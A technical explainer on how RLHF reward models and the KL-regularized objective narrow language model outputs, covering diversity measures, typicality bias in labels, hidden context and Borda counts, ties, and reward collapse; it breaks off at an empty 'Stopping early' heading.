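# How Reward Models Make Language Model Outputs More Alike, and What to Do About It

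## How a reward model steers a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the texts that could follow a prompt, and it writes an answer by drawing from those probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining on large collections of text makes it fluent, but much of what it then writes is not what a user wants. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The language model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, the actions are answers.

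Training a language model against a reward model can make people prefer its outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from human examples. But the training can also narrow what a language model writes. A request often has many good answers, and after training the model may give only a few of them.

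### From sampled answers to scores

The request "Write a metaphor about time" has no single correct reply, but two studies found that one idea, time as a river, dominated language models' answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave the request to 25 models, 50 times each, and saw two main groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and dispute that there are two main groups. Of their 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest compared it to a wide range of other things, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver, a glacier and a candle.

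To train a model on this prompt, a developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are example answers that people wrote. The result is the reference model, written π_ref. Further training starts from the reference model and penalizes the policy, the model being trained, for moving away from it. Three of four samples from the reference model might compare time to a river, a thief and a glacier, and the fourth might be a weak answer such as "Time is long."

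Labelers then compare the samples. Stiennon and colleagues showed them two summaries at a time and asked for the better one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers ranked four to nine answers at once, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. These labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The reward model itself begins as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole on the comparisons. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

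P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the thief metaphor 1.5 and the river 0.5, it predicts a 73% probability that a labeler picks the thief. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks the thief and 1.31 if the labeler picks the river. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other, and the step is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability.

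This loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every answer's score doesn't change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores after training to make the human demonstrations average zero. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler will pick one over the other. It therefore measures how reliably labelers prefer an answer, not necessarily how much better that answer is.

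The finished scores have two common uses. Best-of-n draws n answers from the language model, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. This method requires n generations for every answer a user sees. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) drew 16 answers per prompt in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights. The language model (the policy) writes an answer, the reward model scores the complete text, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes answers with better-than-expected scores more probable. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

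### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, the usual training objective is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula π is the policy, y is an answer drawn from it, and R(y) is the reward model's score for that answer, so E[R(y)] is the average score of the policy's answers. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

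KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

The average is again over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The positive number β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, gives several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers for which the reward model's scores are valid. It also acts as an entropy bonus, which favors spreading probability over many answers. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) explains that without the penalty, the objective has a degenerate solution in which the policy puts all its probability on the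 highest-scoring answer, or on the answers exactly tied for first place. If the glacier scores 2.01 and the thief 2.00, that policy never mentions the thief. Korbak stresses that this would happen even with a reward model that captured human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty in place the optimum is a different distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

In the target distribution of the training, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score and divided by Z. Z is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training.

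To see where the formula above comes from, suppose the policy moves a little probability from the river to the thief. The average score changes in proportion to R(thief) − R(river). The penalty changes too, and by more if the policy already gives the thief far more probability than the reference model does. At the optimum, no such shift can raise the objective, so R(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

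That there is only one optimum follows from a line of algebra. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Maximizing the objective therefore means matching π*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that the gradients also agree, so the direction that raises J is the one that lowers the divergence from π*.

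With three invented metaphors and invented scores, the formula gives these targets:

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Score | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Thief | 0.30 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Glacier | 0.10 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

The river and the thief have equal scores, so the river stays twice as probable as the thief at either setting. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the general rule, in which Z cancels:

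π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

The number of answers that survive therefore depends on the gaps between scores, on β and on the reference model, even if the training algorithm has no flaws. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual objective often has no diverse solution, "even with unlimited compute, high quality data, and perfect optimization".

Korbak reads the same formula more favorably, crediting the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. The two readings are compatible. For any β above zero, the target keeps some probability on every answer the reference model could give, which improves on the objective without a penalty. But that probability may still be too small for anyone to see the answer.

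A rival explanation attributes narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence in the objective is averaged over the policy's samples, a form called reverse KL. Textbooks and Lambert's lecture describe this form as "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution and ignores the others. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this description holds only when the policy is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to approximate two peaks. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks would reproduce both at the optimum, so if it has only one peak there, the target had only one.

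### Why trained models miss the optimum

This describes an ideal endpoint that practical training doesn't reach. Korbak notes that a language model of a given design may be unable to represent the target distribution. The policy also learns only from answers it samples, so it can't be rewarded for a good metaphor it never produces. Developers also end training after a limited number of steps.

Kirk and colleagues found a case where a trained policy did the opposite of what the ideal formula predicts. As β grows, the target approaches the reference model, which gave more varied answers than the policy in their summarization experiments. A larger β should therefore have restored some variety. Instead, raising it made the answers to a single prompt even less varied. The result comes from one task, but it shows that the formula alone cannot predict what a trained model will do.

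According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit the penalty, as do others for training agents that use tools. When β is zero, the ideal optimum is Korbak's single best answer, but training may not move directly toward it. In one run Lambert shows with β = 0, the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. He adds that training on the policy's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty.

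Narrow output from a trained model therefore has at least two possible sources. The scores may define a target that contains few answers, or the optimization may lose answers that the target includes. The central question is how much each contributes. Kirk and colleagues included best-of-n because it helps to separate the two, using the same reward model without the reinforcement learning. The reference model also needs checking, since it may have been narrow from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and that no matched collection of human answers exists, so the dominance of rivers does not by itself show that the reward model caused the narrowing.

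### Measuring how alike the answers are

Per-prompt diversity is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ from each other. Across-prompt diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues compute both from the same samples, 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. With D standing for any measure that gives a set of texts a number:

per-prompt diversity = average over prompts of D(the 16 answers to that prompt)

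across-prompt diversity = D(one answer from each of the 500 prompts)

A model's outputs can be diverse across prompts without being diverse for any single prompt, and vice versa. A model that always uses the same apt metaphor for a given topic, but a different one for each topic, has plenty of diversity across prompts and none per prompt. If a model instead draws on the same 16 images whatever the topic, its responses to each prompt can vary, but there is little diversity across prompts. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out that, for chatbots, varied replies to each message do not guarantee variety over a whole test set.

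The oldest common choice for D counts words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. It penalizes length, because a longer text repeats more words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replace the divisor with the number of different tokens to expect if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. They call the result expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD):

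EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens, C the total number and V the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,522, a text of 30,000 tokens, 6,000 of them different, has a plain distinct score of 0.20 and an EAD of 0.31. On one dialogue dataset, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62. It does little for small samples, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EAD as independent of length. For sixteen answers of 20 tokens each, or 320 tokens in total, the expected number of different tokens is 318, so EAD is almost the same as the plain distinct score.

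Counting words also misses similarity in meaning, since "time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" express the same idea in different words. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, use a classifier that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Each contradiction adds 1 to the diversity score, each entailment subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing, so two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment give a score of 1.

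They tested the measure on replies that people had written with varied wording and either similar or different content. Its correlation with the intended diversity was 0.59, against 0.34 for distinct n-grams. When the diversity came from one of the model's sampling settings instead, distinct n-grams did better, at 0.89 against 0.58. Entailment suits opinions and statements of fact better than imagery. Metaphors such as a river and a thief do not plainly contradict each other, so a varied set of metaphors could score near zero.

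Embedding distance is the most popular measure of how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing texts with similar content close together, and the measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Jiang and colleagues found that a single model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. But Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, so much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question. Not all of it does, since Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

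In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) advise against using average distance at all. They built datasets that differed only in the number of categories, only in the evenness of category sizes, or only in the distance between categories, and checked whether 21 measures put them in the right order. Average distance did worse than several alternatives. For general use they recommend Graph Entropy, which they compute on a graph built from the embeddings, followed by the Vendi score. Each dataset held 10,000 items, so it is unclear whether this ranking of measures carries over to 16 answers to one prompt.

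The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. For n answers, write the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table with 1s on the diagonal, divide the table by n, and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 when all the answers are identical and n when no two have anything in common. Twelve identical "river" answers and four identical "thief" answers, with no similarity between the groups, give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. With eight of each, the score would be 2.

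Going from two equal groups to four and then to eight doubles the Vendi score each time, while the average dissimilarity rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. The score still depends on the scale of the similarities used to compute it. For example, two metaphors with different ideas and a similarity of 0.7 count as 1.53 answers rather than 2. The score also doesn't measure quality, and 16 lines of unrelated gibberish could come close to the maximum, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure that does.

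## Collecting preference labels when many answers are good

When a labeler compares a thief metaphor with a glacier metaphor and picks the thief, the dataset records only that choice. The record is the same whether the labeler strongly preferred the thief or could barely choose. In principle, a reward model can infer the strength of a preference from how often people make each choice. But large datasets usually include each pair only once (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, *ResponseRank*, 2025), so the model has to estimate the strength from other pairs.

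The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, had training and a detailed protocol, but for many pairs they still could not confidently say which answer was better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed pairs from each of two datasets and traced many of the disputes to length, format, personal taste and when a model should refuse. More careful labeling would not prevent these disagreements.

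Pooling labels also hides who chose what. Suppose ten people compare the thief with the glacier and six pick the thief. All ten may be nearly indifferent, or six may love the thief and four may be unable to stand it. If a dataset stores only the majority's choice, both cases look the same as a 10–0 vote. Storing the 60% share distinguishes them from a unanimous vote, but it still doesn't show whether people were indifferent or divided.

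### Typicality bias

Familiarity can settle a close contest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, and they call this typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. They write the reward as

r(y) = q(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

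Here q(y) is the answer's quality and α is the weight of the bias. The answer's probability under a pretrained model is a proxy for familiarity, because pretraining makes common kinds of text probable.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more likely under a pretrained model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean likelihood gap to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

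However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the estimated α could be quality that the correctness rating did not measure. A second check in *Verbalized Sampling* is weaker because it does not control for quality. Five smaller pretrained models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs across four datasets, and GPT-4, rather than people, labeled one of those datasets.

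The consequence for training follows from the target distribution. Putting the biased reward into π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(q(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y))

The last factor equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

The bias raises the exponent above 1, so among equally good answers the likelier ones gain at the expense of the rest. For those answers, the effect is the same as sampling the reference model at a lower temperature. With α = 0.5 and the three metaphors equal in quality, the targets are:

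| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Target at β = 1 (exponent 1.5) | Target at β = 0.25 (exponent 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Thief | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Glacier | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

A rare answer can still become more probable than a common one if it is good enough. For the glacier to become as probable as the river, its quality must exceed the river's by (α + β) · log 6, where 6 is the ratio of their reference probabilities. At β = 0.25, the required lead is 1.34, compared with 0.45 if α were zero. Weakening the KL penalty reduces the required lead, but never below α · log 6.

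The HelpSteer estimates need rescaling before they are used in this formula, because they apply to the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If all the answers have T tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(T · β). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 2.1 for ten-token metaphors and 1.1 for 100-token answers.

More labels of the same kind would not help, since they would only measure the biased preference more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep the bias. Whether this preference counts as a bias depends on the purpose. If people do enjoy a familiar metaphor more, the reward model has learned their preference correctly. But labelers judge each pair in isolation, and nobody asks them how a thousand users would feel about all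 getting the same metaphor.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Labelers share typicality bias, but they also differ from one another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when they do. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or the instructions the labeler followed. The paper proves that training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that equals an answer's average probability of beating the other answers.

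The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the right total number of wins for every answer a:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Both sums run over the other answers b. The left side grows with r(a), so the answer with the most wins on the right must have the highest score.

Suppose 60% of labelers rank the river first, the thief second and the glacier third. The other 40% find the river stale and rank the thief first, the glacier second and the river last. Solving the equation for all three answers, with the glacier's score set to zero, gives:

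| Answer | Beats river | Beats thief | Beats glacier | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Thief | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Glacier | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

The thief gets the highest score although most people prefer the river to either alternative. The fitted model predicts that only 42% will choose the river over the thief, but 60% do. No single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, and the thief's score is pulled up by its unanimous wins over the glacier. If the collector had left out the glacier, the river would have scored 0.41 higher than the thief. The choice of answers to compare can therefore change which one scores highest, even if nobody's opinion changes.

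Borda counts also give labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the river's supporters falsely said they preferred the glacier to the thief, the thief's count would fall to 0.40 and the glacier's would rise to 0.50, leaving the river first with 0.60.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer. A 60–40 vote for one answer could come from a majority that barely prefers it and a minority that hates it, or from a majority that loves it and a minority that barely prefers the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the reward model learns to score that information low. The minority who needed it lose far more than the majority gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove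 that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The Borda theorem assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly at random and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real pairs usually come from a language model's samples, and a neural network's scores for similar answers move together, so the result holds only approximately. Pooling does recover the ranking by average benefit if the different contexts add the same kind of random noise to every answer.

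Hidden context can be detected to some extent. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and computed the share of the variation in scores that the answer itself explains. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. It dropped because the combined data mixed two sets of instructions. Collectors can avoid this by storing the instructions with each label. The damage can grow after collection. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can turn a slight majority in pooled labels into a strong preference.

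### Allowing ties

A third button that reads "about equal" costs little per comparison. To see what it changes, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ · exp(r(B)))

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after subtracting the probabilities that A wins and that B wins from 1, and a larger θ makes ties more common. At θ = 3, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time.

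Liu, Ge and Zhu show that forced choices understate the differences between answers if labelers settle ties at random. At θ = 3, where two equally good answers tie half the time, the reward model learns a margin of 0.77 when the true margin is 1. Labelers with a typicality bias tend to settle ties in favor of the more familiar answer. If they do so 70% of the time, that answer wins 60% of the comparisons between two equally good ones, and the reward model learns a margin of 0.41 when the true margin is zero. Letting labelers mark ties would keep those votes out of the margin. It's unclear how much of the bias that would remove, since labelers may also see a familiar answer as clearly better.

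There is little experimental evidence for training with ties, and most of it comes from outside text. Liu, Ge and Zhu found that training with ties beat training without them, but they used ties labeled by language models because human data with ties is scarce and expensive. For video, *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the plain Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable margins and that a loss with a tie option pulls those margins toward zero. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how simple game environments behave, compared leaving tied pairs out with counting them as half a win for each side. The differences were small, and neither method was consistently better.

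A tie also needs a definition. *SoliReward* (2025), another video project, warns that wrongly marking pairs as ties makes a reward model worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. A tie can also hide a trade-off. In *EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, one image in a tied pair might follow the instruction better while the other looks better. *EditReward* turns such a pair into two training examples with opposite labels. For text, asking separately about accuracy and style would show whether two answers are alike or good in different ways.

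### Asking several people, and asking how strongly

Collecting several labels per pair shows how divided people are, but with four labels per pair, the same budget covers only a quarter as many pairs. The best evidence that agreement is informative comes from Kaufmann and colleagues. They used MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair from 227 crowdworkers, and trained a reward model to give wider margins to pairs on which the labelers agreed more. This method scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the standard loss on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and matched the standard loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Each pair still needed four labels, however, so the result does not show that labeling one pair four times is better than labeling four pairs once.

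The simplest way to use several votes is to train on the share each answer received. If three of four labelers choose the thief, the loss is lowest at a reward margin of 1.10, where the predicted probability is 75%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with training on majority labels on four datasets. Training on shares produced smaller margins, but majority labels sometimes gave higher accuracy. On MultiPref, for example, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 75.9% on the original RewardBench when trained on majority labels and 71.7% when trained on shares. On a second benchmark, the majority-label model scored lower, at 57.1% against 59.3%, and its predicted probabilities were less reliable.

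The two kinds of label worked about equally well in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning the policy trained on majority labels soon lost quality. Fang and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model, not with people.

Even the share of votes for each answer can't distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from labelers who are all indifferent. A collector should therefore store each vote with an anonymous labeler ID, so that later work can look for such groups. Detecting any disagreement takes at least two labels per pair, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to drop the pairs that had fewer. Few datasets have as many as the 25 labels per pair that Jiang and colleagues collected.

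Asking each labeler whether a preference is slight or clear is much cheaper. It also addresses the gap shown by the Pell Grant example, because it records something about how much people care. So far the gain looks small. On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues found that using these stated strengths added 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, which was not statistically significant. Because labelers may use "slight" and "clear" differently, they compared strengths only within each labeler's own answers. Response times, which cost nothing to record, did not help on MultiPref, although they had worked well in simulations, where the method matched the standard loss with only 61% to 83% of the data. MultiPref's labelers also had to fill in categories and justifications, which may have obscured the signal in their response times.

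### Asking how open-ended the prompt is

A split vote means different things for different prompts. If four people split evenly over an arithmetic answer, some of them probably made a mistake, and an expert should settle it. An even split over two metaphors is worth recording. Skywork-Reward-V2 similarly separates objective preferences from subjective ones.

A language model can sort prompts by whether they allow one valid answer or several, for far less than human labels cost. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort real user queries this way, which gave 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. People then checked 100 of the open-ended queries. Jiang and colleagues were studying the diversity of answers, so their results do not show that such labels improve a reward model.

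The label could still help decide how many judgments to collect for each prompt. With 4,000 judgments for 1,000 closed prompts and 1,000 open ones, a collector could get one judgment for each closed pair and three for each open pair. But a yes-or-no label is crude. Nearly a quarter of the open-ended queries ask for an explanation of a concept, such as photosynthesis, which can be explained in many ways but also explained incorrectly. Prompts like these need a correctness rating as well as a preference.

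## Choosing a ranking loss: why every prompt can end up with the same scores

Labeling a prompt as open-ended doesn't affect a reward model unless the training loss uses the label, and the standard loss does not. Song, Cai and colleagues described a possible result in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023). Late in training on ranked answers, their reward models gave every prompt the same distribution of scores. They call this reward collapse and consider it a defect. They argue that scores should cover a continuous range when the prompt asks for a short story about your best friend, but that each answer to a question about the capital of New Zealand should score either high or low.

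### How the prompt drops out

Suppose a labeler ranks n answers to one prompt from best to worst, and the reward model gives them the scores r₁ to rₙ. Training maximizes a sum over every pair in the ranking:

Σ U(r_i − r_j), over all pairs in which answer i ranks above answer j

U is an increasing function, so the sum grows as the better answer's score rises relative to the worse one's in each pair. With U(z) = log σ(z), the sum is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. The prompt can influence the scores because the reward model takes it as an input, but the sum depends on the prompt only through those scores.

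The full training objective adds up these sums over all prompts. A network with limited capacity or little training can't maximize every sum, so its scores are a compromise between prompts. A large network that trains for many epochs (passes over the data) can give each training answer almost any score, so it can maximize each prompt's sum separately. If every prompt has n ranked answers, the same n scores maximize every sum. The best short story then gets the same score as the correct capital, the second-best story gets the same score as the second-ranked capital, and so on down the list.

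Repeated votes on the same pair of responses could supply information the formula lacks, because a 60% majority calls for a smaller margin between their scores than a 95% majority. But a single strict ranking treats every pair as if the vote were unanimous. Reward collapse therefore depends on having rankings without contradictions and a network that fits them completely.

### The optimal scores

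To find the solution, Song and colleagues require every score to lie between 0 and 1. Because U is increasing, the best answer then gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Without these limits, the solutions for two prompts could differ by a constant.

With four ranked answers, the top score is 1 and the bottom score is 0, so only the middle two remain to be found. If U(z) = z, the six pairwise gaps add up to 3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄. This total increases with r₂ and decreases with r₃, so the optimal scores are 1, 1, 0, 0.

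If U(z) = log z, a tie is infinitely costly, because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero. The problem is symmetric, so r₃ = 1 − r₂. Writing x for r₂, the sum becomes

2 log(1 − x) + 2 log x + log(2x − 1)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5x² − 5x + 1 = 0, whose solution above one half is x = 0.72. The scores are 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0. The function U(z) = −1/z penalizes small gaps even more heavily and brings the scores closer to equal spacing, at 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0.

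The standard log-sigmoid function gives the same scores as the linear one. Its slope is 0.50 at a gap of 0 and 0.27 at a gap of 1. Lowering the second answer's score from 1 would gain 0.50 per unit by widening its gap to the best answer, but lose 0.54 by narrowing its gaps to the two answers at 0. So the second answer stays at 1, and by symmetry the third stays at 0.

Song and colleagues prove that as the number of ranked answers grows, the optimal scores approach the same distribution for every prompt. Their proof assumes that scores lie in [0, 1] and that U is strongly concave, meaning that its slope always falls at some minimum rate. The limiting distribution maximizes the average of U(|X − X′|), where X and X′ are two independent draws from it. The linear function is not strongly concave and can leave a score undetermined. With five answers, for example, the middle one could get any score.

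| U(z) | Scores of four answers | Distribution for many answers | Share of answers above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Half at 1, half at 0 | 50% |
| log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | About 38% at 1, 38% at 0, the rest in between | 41% |
| log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Arcsine distribution, densest near 0 and 1 | 20% |
| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | Uniform | 10% |

The uniform limit for −1/z needs a separate argument because the average in the theorem is infinite for that function, whatever the distribution. Under log-sigmoid, scores pile up at exactly 0 and exactly 1 (point masses) because the function has a finite slope at zero. Separating two answers tied at the top therefore gains only a limited amount, and the loss of distance from the answers below can outweigh that gain. The 38% comes from solving the optimality condition for the plain log-sigmoid function on this range, and it would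 change with a different range.

### Two experiments

Song and colleagues tested for the effect by training GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, as a reward model. They trained it for ten epochs on 128 prompts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with five ranked answers per prompt. As training went on, the score distributions of different prompts became nearly the same.

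These conditions make memorization easy. Five answers form ten pairs, so the dataset has 1,280 comparisons, and the model has about a million parameters per comparison. The experiment confirms that collapse can happen in a real network, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

In a second experiment, they trained DeBERTa V3, a smaller language model, on 8,192 questions from LongForm, a dataset of instructions paired with long texts. They used the length of an answer as its true reward, which gave them a correct ranking without labelers. When they used the same U for all the questions, open-ended and specific questions got much the same distribution of scores. A loss that used a different U for each kind of question separated the two distributions.

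Ranking answers by length is convenient, but it limits what the result can show. A reward model can learn to rank by length without using the question, whereas human preferences usually depend on the question. The result shows that U shapes a trained network's scores roughly as the theorem predicts, but not that the new scores are closer to what people think of the answers.

### Making the loss depend on the prompt

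Song and colleagues propose this second loss as the remedy. They call it prompt-aware because U depends on the prompt. A developer might use U(z) = z for questions with right and wrong answers, which pushes scores to 0 and 1, and U(z) = −1/z for open-ended requests, which spreads them out. If prompts were labeled by degree of open-endedness, the developer could also choose a function in between, such as U(z) = √z, which concentrates scores near 0 and 1 more than log z does, but without the point masses.

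The label could come from the person who ranks the answers or from a language model, like the one that sorted queries for Jiang and colleagues. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) had GPT-4 sort queries into open-ended ones, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", and closed-ended ones, such as a question about the number of *Fast and Furious* films. They checked 100 of GPT-4's decisions and agreed with about 83%. At that rate, roughly one prompt in six would get the wrong U. A newer model would probably agree with people more often.

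Even a perfect label would leave a problem with closed questions. Suppose the four answers to the New Zealand question are Wellington, Auckland, Christchurch and Sydney. Only Wellington is correct, but U(z) = z gives scores of 1, 1, 0, 0, so Auckland scores the same as Wellington. This happens because the loss uses only the order of the answers, which doesn't show how many are correct. Changing U changes the spacing between a prompt's scores, but the loss still imposes that spacing, so the reward model doesn't learn it from the answers.

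The remedy also requires at least four ranked answers per prompt. With two answers, the optimal scores are 1 and 0 under every increasing U. With three, the middle answer scores 0.5 under every strongly concave U, so the choice among such functions doesn't affect the optimal scores. The labelers for Ouyang and colleagues ranked at least four answers per prompt, but much preference data consists of single pairs. For example, the reward model data in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, has one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt. A prompt-aware loss of this kind would not change the optimal scores for such data.

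Training on ratings avoids the problem more directly. A regression loss penalizes the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating. If people rate the four capitals 4, 0, 0 and 0, and rate four metaphors 3, 3, 3 and 2, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces those numbers, so both the level and the spread of the scores come from the data. This method requires a rating for every answer, and the ratings can be noisy, but it doesn't require labeling prompts as open-ended or collecting a particular number of answers.

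### Stopping early

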